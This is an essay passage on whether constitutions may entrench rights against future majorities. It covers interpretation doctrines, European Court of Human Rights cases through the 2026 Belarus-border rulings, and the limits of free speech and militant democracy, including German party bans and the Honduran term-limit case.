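In *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, González-Ricoy (2013) argues that this reply works only for some rights. Political rights, such as the right to vote or to criticise the government, are democratic because of their content, so the election law based on Japan's 1947 constitution was democratic even though the Allies largely imposed that constitution. Other rights are not closely connected with the form of government, so he thinks their democratic standing depends mainly on how people adopted them. Italy's ban on nuclear power was democratic because Italians chose it in referendums in 1987 and 2011, while Japan's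 constitutional ban on forced marriage was not, because the Japanese did not choose it freely.

Oddly, under this division the founders' vote adds nothing to the democratic standing of free speech, which is a political right, while the ban on torture, which González-Ricoy classes as non-political, owes its standing to a vote in which perhaps nobody now alive took part. He sets aside whether a people can bind itself as a person can, so his account doesn't explain why that vote should count for more than a vote today. The Japanese example also suggests that democratic origins matter less than they seem to, since hardly anyone would see the way Japan got its ban on forced marriage as a reason to repeal it.

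### Ordinary laws bind successors too

US courts accept the principle that one legislature may not bind the next. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2002) argue that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, within any other limits the constitution sets. They question whether entrenchment needs a special defence, since every law already shapes the choices of later legislatures. A statute stays in force until someone repeals it, and the agencies it creates may be hard to abolish. A government that wants to convince its enemies that it will stay strong can station troops abroad, where withdrawing them would be politically damaging. It can instead pass a large military budget that later legislatures may cut only by a two-thirds vote, which the next majority might prefer to the troop deployment.

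They also list things people can do only by binding their successors. A government pays less interest on its debts if lenders know that a later majority can't easily refuse to pay. Legislators can settle a dispute and move on to other business. The same reasoning could apply to rights. A religious minority might agree to join the republic only if guaranteed that a later majority could not close its temples.

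Posner and Vermeule are right that binding one's successors is normal. Jefferson also saw that a law which lasts until repeal gives the past an advantage, and he concluded that ordinary laws should expire too. But a law that requires a supermajority for its repeal binds successors much more than an ordinary law does. Fifty-one members of the republic's assembly can repeal an ordinary law about bicycles in parks, but 66 can't if the law requires a two-thirds vote for its own repeal.

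### The majority that binds its successors

Without any constitutional limits, one generation could still bind the next. A majority of 51 assembly members could close the republic's opposition newspapers and postpone the next election for 50 years. By Jefferson's figures, half of the adults alive 19 years later would have been too young to vote in the last election. To protect their right to choose, the republic needs a limit that the present majority cannot remove.

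Jefferson proposed something similar for debt. He suggested that France's new constitution declare that neither the legislature nor "the nation itself" could validly borrow for longer than 19 years. Madison doubted that Americans would accept such a principle, but he would have welcomed it as a curb on the "unjust or unnecessary burdens" that the living place on their successors. Both men saw that restricting one generation can leave the next one freer. By Jefferson's reasoning, though, the debt rule would also need renewal after 19 years.

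This reply justifies only the rights that keep later choices open, such as the rights to hold regular elections, criticise the government and organise an opposition. Like the argument from fair procedure, it does not cover the ban on torture or most rights to property, privacy or health care.

The ban on torture needs a different defence. If no majority has a right to torture anyone, a ban takes away nothing that later majorities were entitled to, whoever adopted it. This defence depends on the ban being right, so Waldron's objection still applies wherever people reasonably disagree. Few people would defend torturing prisoners for information about minor crimes, but many disagree about abortion, or about how much the state should pay when it takes someone's land. On those questions, the founders have no better claim to the final say than anyone else.

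Even for free speech, the need to protect later majorities justifies entrenching only part of the right. If 66 assembly members want to restrict gambling advertising, they are not stopping anyone from voting them out, so that need is no reason to give the other 34 a veto.

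## Does fixing a right also fix what it means?

The small republic's free speech article forbids the state to punish anyone for expressing an opinion. Its founders probably had speeches and newspapers in mind. A century later, a court has to decide whether the article protects a man who burns the flag, or a company whose advertisements play down the risks of its medicines. The words have not changed, but one generation may interpret them differently from the next. This might let a society keep a right permanently while its values change, but it might also let the society lose the right without ever repealing it.

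### Concepts and conceptions

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known proposal for keeping a right fixed while its content changes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean to forbid only those. If the children later conclude that something he does is unfair, they follow his instruction by refusing to do it. Dworkin said the father had given them the concept of fairness (an abstract standard) rather than his conception of it (his view of which acts are unfair).

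The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments". Its eighteenth-century drafters accepted the death penalty. If they enacted their own conception of cruelty, the death penalty is constitutional until someone amends the text. If they enacted the general concept of cruelty, judges have to decide for themselves whether executions are cruel. Dworkin thought the abstract wording favoured the second reading, because drafters who wanted to ban only certain punishments could have listed them.

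His proposal partly answers the dead-hand objection, since the founders bind later generations only to a question, which those generations answer for themselves. But the choice of question still constrains them, because a judge who has to decide whether a punishment is cruel cannot decide instead whether it reduces crime. Entrenching a concept therefore fixes which reasons count, even if it leaves the conclusion open.

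### Three strokes of the birch

In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man, a self-governing British dependency, sentenced 15-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assaulting an older pupil. Two policemen held him over a table while a third beat him. In *Case of Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether the birching violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that bans torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment".

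The Court did not think Tyrer had suffered enough for the birching to count as torture or inhuman punishment, so it considered whether the birching was degrading. Since almost any punishment humiliates people somewhat, the Court required humiliation beyond the usual level. By six votes to one, it found that the birching reached this level, because officials had used violence on a boy and treated him as an object in their power.

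The island's attorney general argued that birching did not outrage local opinion. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep it, and about 31,000 of the 45,000 voters, or 69 per cent, had signed a petition in its favour. That share would satisfy most supermajority rules. The Court replied that people might think the birch deterred crime because it was degrading, and that a degrading punishment is still degrading even if it works. It called the Convention "a living instrument" that judges must interpret "in the light of present-day conditions", and said that commonly accepted standards in the other member states had influenced its decision.

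The Court gave little evidence for those standards. Great Britain had abolished judicial corporal punishment in 1948 and Northern Ireland in 1968. The Court added that most member states did not appear to use it and that the island had been reviewing its own law for years, but it cited no survey. Birching was lawful on the island when Britain extended the Convention there in 1953, so the British government can hardly have thought it was agreeing to a ban. It still accepted the judgment. In *HC Deb 21 November 1978 vol 958 cc518-9W* (1978), the official record of a parliamentary answer, the home secretary reported telling the island that birching now broke the Convention.

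The Court's method differs from Dworkin's. He wanted judges to ask whether a punishment really is degrading, with other countries' practice as at most evidence of the answer. If commonly accepted standards settled the question instead, the right would shrink once most of Europe brought back flogging. The Court used both kinds of reasoning in *Tyrer* and did not have to choose between them, because they led to the same answer.

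Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, dissented. He pointed out that the Convention does not define "degrading", so judges have to supply its meaning from outside the text. He thought the majority had confused an undesirable punishment with a degrading one and was using the ban for "indirect penal reform". He admitted that his own schooldays might have influenced his view, since boys then regarded beatings as normal and were sometimes proud of them. The six judges in the majority could also have been influenced by their upbringing.

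### Birth certificates and senators

The Court went further in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002). Goodwin was a trans woman whom British law still treated as a man, so she could not marry a man or draw her state pension at 60 as other women did. The Court had rejected similar claims against Britain in 1986, 1990 and 1998, the last time by eleven votes to nine. This time it unanimously found that Britain had violated her rights to private life and to marry.

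European practice had not changed much in those four years. The Court still found no common European approach to the practical problems of legal recognition, but it gave more weight to a continuing international trend towards recognition, including outside Europe. *Goodwin* therefore relied on a trend across a wider group of countries, whereas *Tyrer* had relied on what most member states already did. A trend is easier to find than a consensus, which gives judges more freedom. Parliament accepted the result and passed the Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

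Canadian courts have a similar doctrine, which treats the constitution as "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Lord Sankey wrote this in 1929 for the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, in a case about whether women could be appointed to the Senate. Canada's constitution of 1867 allowed the appointment of "qualified persons". The Supreme Court of Canada had held in 1928 that this excluded women, because women could not hold public office in 1867. The Privy Council reversed that decision.

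The natural limits are hard to identify. In 2004 opponents of same-sex marriage told the Supreme Court of Canada that the word "marriage" in the 1867 text could only mean a union of a man and a woman. The Court answered that a natural limit must have an objective core of meaning, and that the only core the parties agreed on was a voluntary union of two people that excludes all others. On this approach, a limit may no longer hold if enough people dispute it.

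### Fixing the meaning at enactment

Originalists think a clause keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it, and that anyone who wants a different rule should amend the text. Early originalists looked for the drafters' intentions, but most now ask how an informed reader at the time would have understood the clause.

Everyone reads some words in a constitution in their original sense. The US Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence", which in 1787 meant riots and uprisings. The phrase now usually means abuse within families, but nobody reads the clause that way. Dworkin agreed that judges should give the words their original sense, but he disagreed with originalists about whether "cruel" originally meant "cruel by the standards of 1791" or simply "cruel".

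Justice Antonin Scalia, the most prominent American originalist, thought it had to mean the first, which implies that Tyrer should have lost. He argued that people write a bill of rights because they fear that later generations will become worse, and a right that follows later opinion can't protect anyone from that. In 1989 he doubted that he could bring himself to uphold a law that allowed flogging, but in 2013 he told an interviewer that such a law would be very stupid and still constitutional.

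The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport add that a supermajority approved the clause with its original meaning, and that none has approved the meaning judges prefer today. This is a good argument where amendment is a realistic option, but it fails for a right that nobody may amend, as the table shows.

| | The right can be amended | The right is unamendable |
|---|---|---|
| Judges must apply the original meaning | Amenders can update the right | Nobody can lawfully update the right |
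| Judges may revise the meaning | Judges can update it, and amenders can overrule them | Judges can update it, and nobody can lawfully overrule them |

If the republic makes its free speech article unamendable, it has to accept one of the two outcomes in the last column. Either the founders' conception of free speech is permanent, or judges have final authority over what the article means until the country replaces its whole constitution.

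### A bill of rights as common law

The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow prefers the second. In *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review* (2007), he compares a bill of rights to the law of negligence, which English judges built up case by case. In 1932, they held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a customer who found a snail in her ginger beer, and later judges worked out who else is owed one. Each decision constrains the next, but judges can distinguish or overrule an old case when it produces bad results.

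Waluchow offers this as a reply to Waldron's objection that founders should not settle questions people reasonably dispute. He argues that founders who adopt a bill of rights are admitting that they don't know all the answers and setting up a way to find them. He wants judges to apply the community's constitutional morality, meaning the commitments already present in its laws, precedents and considered judgments, rather than their own private morality. For example, a majority might oppose same-sex marriage in a poll while its laws commit it to treating people equally. A judge who enforces that commitment despite the poll is holding people to their own principles.

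The Isle of Man is a difficult case for this theory. The island's law allowed birching, and its parliament and most of its voters supported it. Perhaps a judge could have found a deeper local commitment to dignity that ruled it out, but the Strasbourg court took its standard from other countries. Waluchow could reply that the island belonged to a wider European community. But then the result depends on how broadly the judge defines the community, and the community's own morality can't settle that.

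### Rights that state aspirations

The American legal scholar Michael Dorf argues in *The Aspirational Constitution* (2009) that people often entrench rights to change things, rather than to preserve values they already share. Before the Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in 1920, most states denied them full voting rights. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 targeted the Black Codes, which restricted the freedom of former slaves in the South. The amendment largely failed in its first century. White southern governments imposed segregation and took the vote away from most black citizens, who began to gain the equality it promised only in the 1950s and 1960s.

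Dorf compares such a clause to a message in a bottle. A later generation decides whether to open the bottle and live by the message, and it also largely decides what the message is. He concludes that the dead do not rule the living through these clauses, because the clauses have no effect until the living adopt the values as their own.

He acknowledges that this only moves the problem, because people at time 1 write the clause, people at time 2 give it force, and people at time 3 inherit a reading that they can't change by an ordinary vote. His example is *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the US Supreme Court read the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) as protecting abortion. He gives three replies. First, majorities at all times give too little weight to rights. Second, American judges can strike down regulations but not adopt them, so judicial review mainly guards against too much regulation. Third,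 the Supreme Court usually overturns precedents that conflict sharply with current opinion.

The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, which shows that the people of 1973 had not bound their successors permanently. But the change came after new justices joined the Court, when polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep *Roe*, so judges can abandon a precedent without public support.

Dorf's account explains equality clauses well. It is less reassuring about torture or censorship, where people want protection against a later change of mind. If each generation decides what the message is, a generation that wants to torture prisoners can decide that the message allows it. Dorf accepts that a clause meant to prevent backsliding fits more naturally with originalism.

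### Too abstract or too specific

Whoever interprets an abstract right has much of the power to revise it. The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber, which decides its most important cases, has 17 judges, so nine of them can change what the Convention requires. Amending the Convention's text takes the agreement of all 46 member states. Because the court is the easier route, people who want change will mostly go through it, and voters have no direct part in its decisions.

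A specific right leaves judges less to interpret, but it can become outdated. Dorf imagines a constitution that allows the police to search a house only if there is at least a one-in-four chance of finding evidence. Several hundred years later, a deadlier kind of criminal appears, and the public wants to lower the threshold to one in ten. The founders chose one in four for different conditions, and it's not clear why that number should prevail.

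Real constitutions contain such numbers. Since 1791 the US Constitution has guaranteed a jury in federal civil cases over more than 20 dollars, a substantial sum then but less than many restaurant bills now. Specific words can also protect too little. The Fourth Amendment covers searches of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line outside a house was not a search, because the police had neither entered the house nor taken any object. The Court did not abandon that reading until 1967.

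Founders can ban torture in general and also name some of the methods the ban covers. This keeps the named methods out of dispute, though a government might argue that any method missing from the list is allowed.

### What still limits an interpreter

Judges who interpret an abstract right are limited in what they can decide. They have to wait for someone to bring a case, give reasons in public, and deal with earlier decisions. The wording of the right rules out some readings. For example, a ban on torture can't be read as a right to a pension. Judges also depend on governments to carry out their judgments, as Britain did after *Tyrer*.

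Politicians have some control over who the judges are. Each member state proposes three candidates for the Strasbourg court, and an assembly of national parliamentarians elects one of them for a single term of nine years. In November 2026 the assembly's standing committee made interference a little harder by stopping governments from withdrawing or altering their lists on their own initiative after the submission deadline, as Adevărul's *Se schimbă regulile pentru alegerea judecătorilor la CEDO* (2026) describes.

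These limits slow change and rule out extreme readings, but they don't keep a right's content close to the original. Several of them work by making judges pay attention to current opinion.

### European governments and the Strasbourg court

Since 2025, European governments have tried to change how the Strasbourg court interprets the Convention in migration cases. That year, the leaders of nine EU countries, including Italy, Denmark and Poland, argued in an open letter that the Court's decisions on expelling foreign criminals had protected the "wrong people", according to AP's *Dozens of European nations sign off on new interpretation of rights convention* (2026). On 15 May 2026, all 46 Council of Europe member states adopted the Chișinău Declaration at a meeting of their foreign ministers in Moldova's capital.

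The Declaration is not binding, and Jha (2026) writes in *Soft Words, Hard Borders* that it "changes nothing" in strictly legal terms. It reaffirms the Court's independence but also stresses states' right to control their borders. It says the threshold for inhuman or degrading treatment should remain "high and constant", according to Anadolu's *Rights groups warn Europe migration declaration could weaken protections*, which also reports Amnesty International's fear of a two-tier system with weaker rights for migrants. Supporters say the Declaration only clarifies how the Convention should work.

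The legal scholar Daniel Thym (2026) observes in *The Chișinău Declaration* that the governments also used the Court's own doctrine, appealing to the living instrument and present-day conditions to limit migrants' rights. He calls this "reversed dynamism". From 1989 to the early 2010s, the Court had greatly expanded these rights, for instance by protecting people from removal to places where they would face extreme poverty. If changed conditions justified the expansion, the Court can't rule out in principle that they might justify a contraction. This argument is weaker against Dworkin's version of the proposal, because a declaration by 46 governments is evidence of what governments want but little evidence of what is degrading.

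Thym expected the first test to be a group of cases about Belarus. In 2021 and 2022 its government had encouraged or forced migrants across its borders to destabilise its neighbours. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania sent some of them back without examining their asylum requests. Because the ban on degrading treatment is absolute, the three states could not argue that an emergency justified breaking it, so the dispute had to be about what the ban required.

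The Grand Chamber ruled on 24 November 2026. Its earlier case law required a state that sends asylum seekers to another country without examining their claims to check whether they would have access to a proper asylum procedure there. In a press release, *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), the Court explained that this check makes little sense when the other country is itself exploiting the migrants. Border authorities now have to identify only two groups before sending people back to such a country:

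- people who are evidently vulnerable, for example because of age, illness or disability
- people with a specific basis for claiming that they would evidently face a real and immediate threat to life or risk of ill-treatment

The Court found that Latvia had violated the ban by returning children and the relatives with them, but not by returning the other adults. It found that Poland had violated the ban by removing an Afghan man despite the Court's interim order. By eleven votes to six, it found that Lithuania had not violated the ban by returning four Cubans. However, Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026) reports that Lithuania has to pay each of them €15,000 because it had detained migrants automatically, without individual decisions.

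The judgments don't prove that the governments' pressure worked. Thym notes that the Court had already made an exception for some people who cross borders irregularly, and it had good reason to treat deliberate exploitation by a hostile state as a new problem. He also thinks some adjustment by the judges may protect the Convention, since refusing to adjust could drive states such as Britain to leave it.

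### Keeping the name and losing the content

European Law Blog's *The Grand Chamber's Instrumentalisation Judgments* criticises the new approach as a de facto derogation, meaning that the Court has in effect let states suspend a right that the Convention never allows them to suspend. Lithuania had returned the four Cubans six times in ten days, and they said they had asked for asylum each time. The Court still holds that no state may send anyone to a place where they face a real risk of torture, and the right's wording and absolute status haven't changed. But the right requires less of states than it did before, because someone in real danger who can't produce evidence at the border may now be sent back lawfully.

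The Latvian and Polish outcomes show that the right has not become empty, but a long series of such decisions could narrow it much further. Suppose each leading case removes 2 per cent of the situations that a right still covers, and no case restores any. About half of the original coverage is left after 34 cases, and only 13 per cent after 100. The judges in each case could truthfully say that they had barely departed from the previous decision. Respect for precedent doesn't prevent this, because each court compares its decision with the last one instead of with the starting point.

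The American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argues that every right has paradigm cases, the abuses its adopters plainly meant to end, and that judges may extend the right in any direction as long as it still covers those cases. On this view, the Fourteenth Amendment has to forbid the Black Codes, whatever else it means. Likewise, the republic's free speech article would always have to protect an editor who criticises the government, but whether it protects flag burning or medical advertising would remain open to argument.

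This protects the core better than precedent does, and it requires less of the founders than a full list of rules. A government can still get around it by changing the charge. If it prosecutes the editor for tax evasion or supporting terrorism, a court has to recognize the paradigm case despite the different charge.

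## Must free speech protect the case for ending free speech?

Free speech is one of the main ways a society changes its values, and it is also a value the society could change. Suppose an editor in the small republic writes a series of editorials arguing that the country should repeal its free speech article and appoint censors. She calls for no violence and breaks no other law. If the courts protect her, they protect a campaign against the right she is using, but if they punish her, citizens can no longer discuss whether the right is worth having.

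### Mill, Meiklejohn and Scanlon

MacAskill compares his own case for letting many cultures compete to John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression, as Reason points out. Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) starts from human fallibility:

1. An opinion that the authorities want to suppress might be true.
2. They may feel certain that it is false, but people in the past felt certain of many things that were wrong.
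3. People correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and they need discussion to work out what the experience means.
4. We are therefore entitled to rely on a belief only if other people have been free to refute it.
5. A government that bans criticism of a belief takes away the best reason for trusting it.

Mill accepted that governments must often act on uncertain beliefs, but he thought that acting on a belief that has survived criticism is very different from preventing the criticism. A censor who bans an opinion as dangerous, whether or not it is true, can still be wrong about the danger.

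All five steps apply to the belief that free speech is valuable. Mill accepted this, writing in a footnote that people should be free to argue for any doctrine, "however immoral it may be considered". But he also thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free". Mill did not extend this to whole nations. If we do, citizens are free to hear the case for ending free speech but not to end it. The case for stopping a nation is, if anything, stronger, because a majority that appoints censors silences everyone, while the man gives up only his own freedom.

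The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn defended free speech less as a way to find the truth than as something voters need. In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), he imagined a town meeting deciding a local question. The chair may stop a speaker for rambling or repeating others, but not because her view seems false or dangerous, since the voters would then decide without hearing something relevant. By this reasoning, citizens who might have to vote on the free speech article need to hear the editor. It is less clear why they need to hear her if Article 3 bars them from changing the free speech article.

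T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) bases free speech on autonomy, by which he meant people's authority to judge for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. Autonomous people could not accept a government that decides which arguments are safe for them to hear. The government therefore may not restrict speech merely because listeners might come to believe something false, or because a speaker might convince them that a harmful act is worth doing. But it may ban leaflets that explain how to make nerve gas at home, since these supply a means of killing rather than a reason for it.

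Scanlon's principle protects the editor even if she is likely to succeed, because she only gives people reasons. But a vote to create such a government would not make it legitimate if autonomous people could not accept it. Scanlon decided in 1979 that his principle was too rigid, partly because it left too little room for laws against deceptive advertising. The advertising objection does not apply to the editor, because she deceives nobody.

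### Giving dictatorship its chance

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes went further than Mill or Scanlon. Benjamin Gitlow, an American socialist, had published a manifesto that called for revolution through mass strikes, and New York convicted him of advocating the violent overthrow of the government. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1925, seven to two. Teaching American History's *Gitlow v. New York* explains that the majority asked only whether the state had acted reasonably, an easy standard to meet.

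Holmes dissented because Gitlow's small group posed no present danger. The majority had called the manifesto an incitement. Holmes replied that every idea is an incitement, because people act on what they believe unless something else outweighs it. If the community's dominant forces eventually accept the beliefs behind proletarian dictatorship, he wrote, free speech means that those beliefs "should be given their chance and have their way" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Gitlow v. New York*).

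To "have their way", the believers must be able to set up the dictatorship as well as argue for it. But a dictatorship would not give the next set of beliefs the same chance, so Holmes's principle might apply only once. He may have thought that no court could stop the dominant forces of a community. That prediction is plausible, but it gives judges no reason to help those forces.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court discussed the *Gitlow* dissent and upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders. Its leading opinion weighed how bad the threatened harm was, discounted by how unlikely it was. Anyone worried about permanent lock-in could use this formula to justify a great deal of censorship. Suppose a court would punish speech that creates a 10 per cent chance of a riot, and thinks the permanent end of free government would be 10,000 times as bad. It should then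 also punish speech that creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending free government, a risk that almost any critic of democracy might create.

The Court adopted a stricter test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, had told a rally that there might have to be some revenge if the government kept suppressing white people, and Ohio convicted him under a law much like New York's. The Court unanimously reversed. It held that a state may punish a speaker for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so.

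Under *Brandenburg*, a harm gets no extra weight for being enormous, so a court can't use a remote catastrophe to justify censorship. The editor would clearly win because, even if Article 3 makes the repeal she wants unlawful, she is not urging anyone to do it immediately. The test also doesn't restrain a movement that wins elections and changes the law peacefully. The US Constitution leaves that restraint to its amendment rule, under which two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states could repeal the First Amendment.

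### Refusing to tolerate the intolerant

Karl Popper set out the paradox of tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that "suppression would certainly be most unwise" as long as argument and public opinion can keep intolerant ideas in check. But he claimed a right to suppress them "if necessary even by force" because their supporters might refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and answer with fists or pistols. People often quote the paradox as if he wanted to silence everyone who is intolerant.

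The editor is arguing, so on this test the republic should leave her alone. But in the same note Popper proposes making incitement to intolerance a crime, like incitement to murder, and a prosecutor could try to stretch that law to cover her. Popper did not think any rule could make democracy completely safe. If a majority ever voted to destroy it, he wrote, this would show only that there is no foolproof way to avoid tyranny.

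John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a sect that would silence everyone else can't complain of being silenced, because it would be appealing to a principle it rejects. Even so, he thought others may silence it only if they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. He expected most intolerant groups to become more tolerant after living under free institutions, unless they were very strong to begin with or grew too fast for this to happen.

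The German jurist Karl Loewenstein, who had fled to the United States, thought such patience was dangerous. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937), he argued that fascism was a technique for taking power rather than a set of ideas, so democracies could not defeat it by debate. Fascists used elections, rallies and a free press to gain followers, and planned to abolish all three. He urged democracies to ban subversive parties, private militias and political uniforms. Lawyers now use his phrase "militant democracy" for any democracy that restricts the political activity of those who aim to abolish it.

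The history of the period gives him mixed support. In Weimar Germany, several states banned Hitler from speaking in public in the mid-1920s, and the national government banned his stormtroopers in April 1932, though the next government lifted the ban two months later. Critics of militant democracy conclude that such measures don't work, while its supporters blame weak enforcement. In Estonia, the head of government, Konstantin Päts, claimed to be defending democracy when he arrested the leaders of a far-right veterans' movement in 1934, when it seemed likely to win the coming elections. He then ended democracy there by postponing the elections and banning all political parties.

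Even honest judges will ban some parties by mistake. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 extremist parties would abolish elections if they won, and that a court judges 90 per cent of each group correctly. It will ban 18 dangerous parties and 98 that would have left elections alone, so about 84 per cent of its bans are mistakes. The bans could still be worthwhile if the 18 were close to power. If most of them had no chance of winning, the court has silenced many voters and prevented little harm.

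### Party bans in Germany

German law has moved towards banning only parties that could succeed. Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the country's existence. Only the federal government or one of the two houses of parliament can apply for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. The court has banned two parties in 75 years, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). It banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

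In January 2017 the Court declined to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). It found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, which would violate human dignity. But it found no weighty evidence that the party could succeed, and the party had no seats in any state parliament. The Court abandoned its 1956 view that it could ban a party with no prospect of success. It also said that a ban does not punish beliefs as such, because a party can be banned only if it is actively working to bring down the constitutional order.

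Later that year, parliament amended Article 21 to let the Court withdraw public funding from a party with such aims, even if the party has no chance of achieving them. The Court first used this power in January 2024, against the same party under a new name.

The 2017 ruling makes wrongful bans of tiny parties less likely, but it also makes a party easier to ban as more people vote for it. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026 and fell three seats short of a majority, according to The Irish Times' *Germany’s far-right AfD seeks support to rule after state election win* (2026). Christoph Möllers, a constitutional lawyer who took part in the NPD case, thinks people underestimate the risk of winning a case against the AfD. After a ban, Saxony-Anhalt's parliament would lose nearly half its members, which would call its legitimacy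 into question. The right-wing magazine Freilich's *AfD-Finanzen im Visier* reports that Möllers would now rather withdraw the party's funding.

By early December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD. Several Social Democratic ministers wanted the federal and state governments to set up a working group to assess the evidence, but the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies were sceptical, as dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) describes. The interior ministers' meeting in Hamburg ended without a decision on the party, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Drohnen, Böller, Schutzräume*. Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026) reports that the AfD's co-leader Alice Weidel told an interviewer she expects an application in 2027.

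Many Christian Democrats want to wait for a separate case about the domestic intelligence agency's 2025 classification of the AfD as a confirmed extremist organisation. An administrative court in Cologne suspended the classification in February 2026. The court was sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the free democratic basic order, but not that they shaped the character of the whole party. The full hearing is due to start on 10 March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026). A legal opinion from the Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, reaches the opposite conclusion. News.at's *Gutachten* quotes the opinion's finding that the AfD no longer has any faction that publicly and consistently opposes the radicals.

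A successful ban may not keep a large movement out of power for long. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998, when it was the largest party in parliament, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision in 2003. By then, former members of the party had founded the AKP and won the 2002 election. The ban may have made them more moderate, at least at first.

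### Advocating a change and enacting it

A constitution can protect people who argue for a change while forbidding the change itself. The republic's courts could let the editor publish, her readers form a party, and that party win seats in the assembly. If the party then passed a law appointing censors, the courts would strike it down. Everyone would keep the right to speak and to vote for the candidate they prefer, and the free speech article would stay in force.

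Loewenstein's followers would reply that this protection comes too late. A party that has won an election may replace the judges before it appoints censors. El Salvador's governing party replaced judges before it abolished presidential term limits. The objection is serious where one election gives the winner control of the courts. But it also applies to party bans, since a government that controls the courts can use them to ban its rivals. Where judges are hard to replace, the republic can wait to act until the party tries to enact its program.

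Some constitutions restrict the advocacy too. Turkey's constitution forbids even proposing an amendment to its first three articles. After race riots in 1969, Malaysia allowed parliament to criminalise questioning the constitution's rules on citizenship, the national language, the special position of Malays and the Malay rulers. The restriction applied even to speeches in parliament.

Honduras went furthest. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term in their lifetime and made the limit unamendable. Any official who proposed changing it immediately lost office and could not hold another for ten years. Anyone who promoted a president's re-election could lose their citizenship and, under the penal code, go to prison for five to ten years (Marsteintredet 2015, *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*).

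In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding poll on whether to hold a referendum about calling a constituent assembly. His opponents claimed that he wanted to change the term limit, though he never said so. After he defied a court order to cancel the poll, soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Almost every foreign government called his removal a coup. *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* (2019) explains that his opponents relied heavily on the rule against proposing a change. That rule was meant to stop presidents from clinging to power, but it gave his opponents an excuse to remove him illegally.

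Six years later, politicians from the governing National Party asked the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber to set the same rules aside. Congress had illegally replaced four of the chamber's five judges in 2012. On 22 April 2015, the chamber ruled unanimously that the penalties violated freedom of expression because they stopped citizens from advocating constitutional change. It also set aside the term limit and the ban on amending it, reasoning that they were directly connected to the penalties. It added that the term limit had helped democracy in the past but was no longer needed because power had changed hands peacefully since 1982, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the events of 2009.

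Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, distinguish between the term limit, the ban on amending it and the restrictions on advocacy, and point out that even a good argument against the restrictions is no reason to abolish the limit. This seems right, since a citizen's freedom to argue that presidents should serve twice does not give any president a right to a second term. The judges could have struck down the penalties for advocacy and left Hondurans to debate the limit. Instead, they abolished the limit themselves without anyone having to persuade the voters, which allowed President Juan Orlando Hernández to run again in 2017.

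The chamber had a better reason to worry that Honduras had no lawful way to change its unamendable clauses. A truth commission set up after the coup had concluded that the clauses seemed to prevent even a new constitution, since anyone who called for one was also calling for changes to those clauses. Unamendable clauses in other countries usually still allow a new constitution. The penalties prevented one in Honduras, and striking them down would have been enough to make it lawfully possible again.

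### Attacking a rule that nobody can change

Suppose the republic protects the editor's articles but makes its free speech clause impossible to amend. She could persuade every citizen and the clause would still stand. This would be a problem for Meiklejohn, because he thinks voters need to hear both sides in order to decide, and these voters cannot decide whether to keep the clause.

Her speech may still have some effect. If she persuades enough people, they can replace the whole constitution. She can also influence the details of the right, such as whether it covers advertising or insults to religion, because judges and legislators keep revisiting them. Mill thought that a belief nobody challenges becomes a "dead dogma", which people repeat without understanding. Citizens who have heard the best case for censorship will know why they reject it, though this benefit goes mostly to her opponents.

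These effects shrink as founders block more routes to change. If they could also guarantee that nobody would ever replace the constitution, she would have little more than a right to complain. Founders who wanted that guarantee would even have a reason to suppress inquiry, since an argument that convinces enough judges and soldiers can overturn any rule.

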